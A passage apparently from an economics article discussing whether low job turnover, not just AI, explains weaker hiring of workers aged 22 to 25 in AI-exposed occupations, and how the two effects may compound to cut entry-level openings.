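Low turnover could also explain the young workers' gap. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so people enter them later, and more of the workers aged 22 to 25 in these jobs are new hires. A general hiring slowdown would therefore hurt these young workers most, even without AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they found a similar gap in occupations where few workers have degrees, and among 18-to-21-year-olds, although that group is small and its figures are volatile.

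This explanation may still account for part of the gap, because AI and low turnover can reinforce each other. When few people leave, an employer that wants slightly fewer junior staff has to cut hiring sharply. A modest effect of AI on the number of jobs could then cause a much larger fall in the number of first jobs available. An industry's current hiring rate is therefore likely to be a better guide to the prospects of entrants and displaced workers than its churn before 2022.
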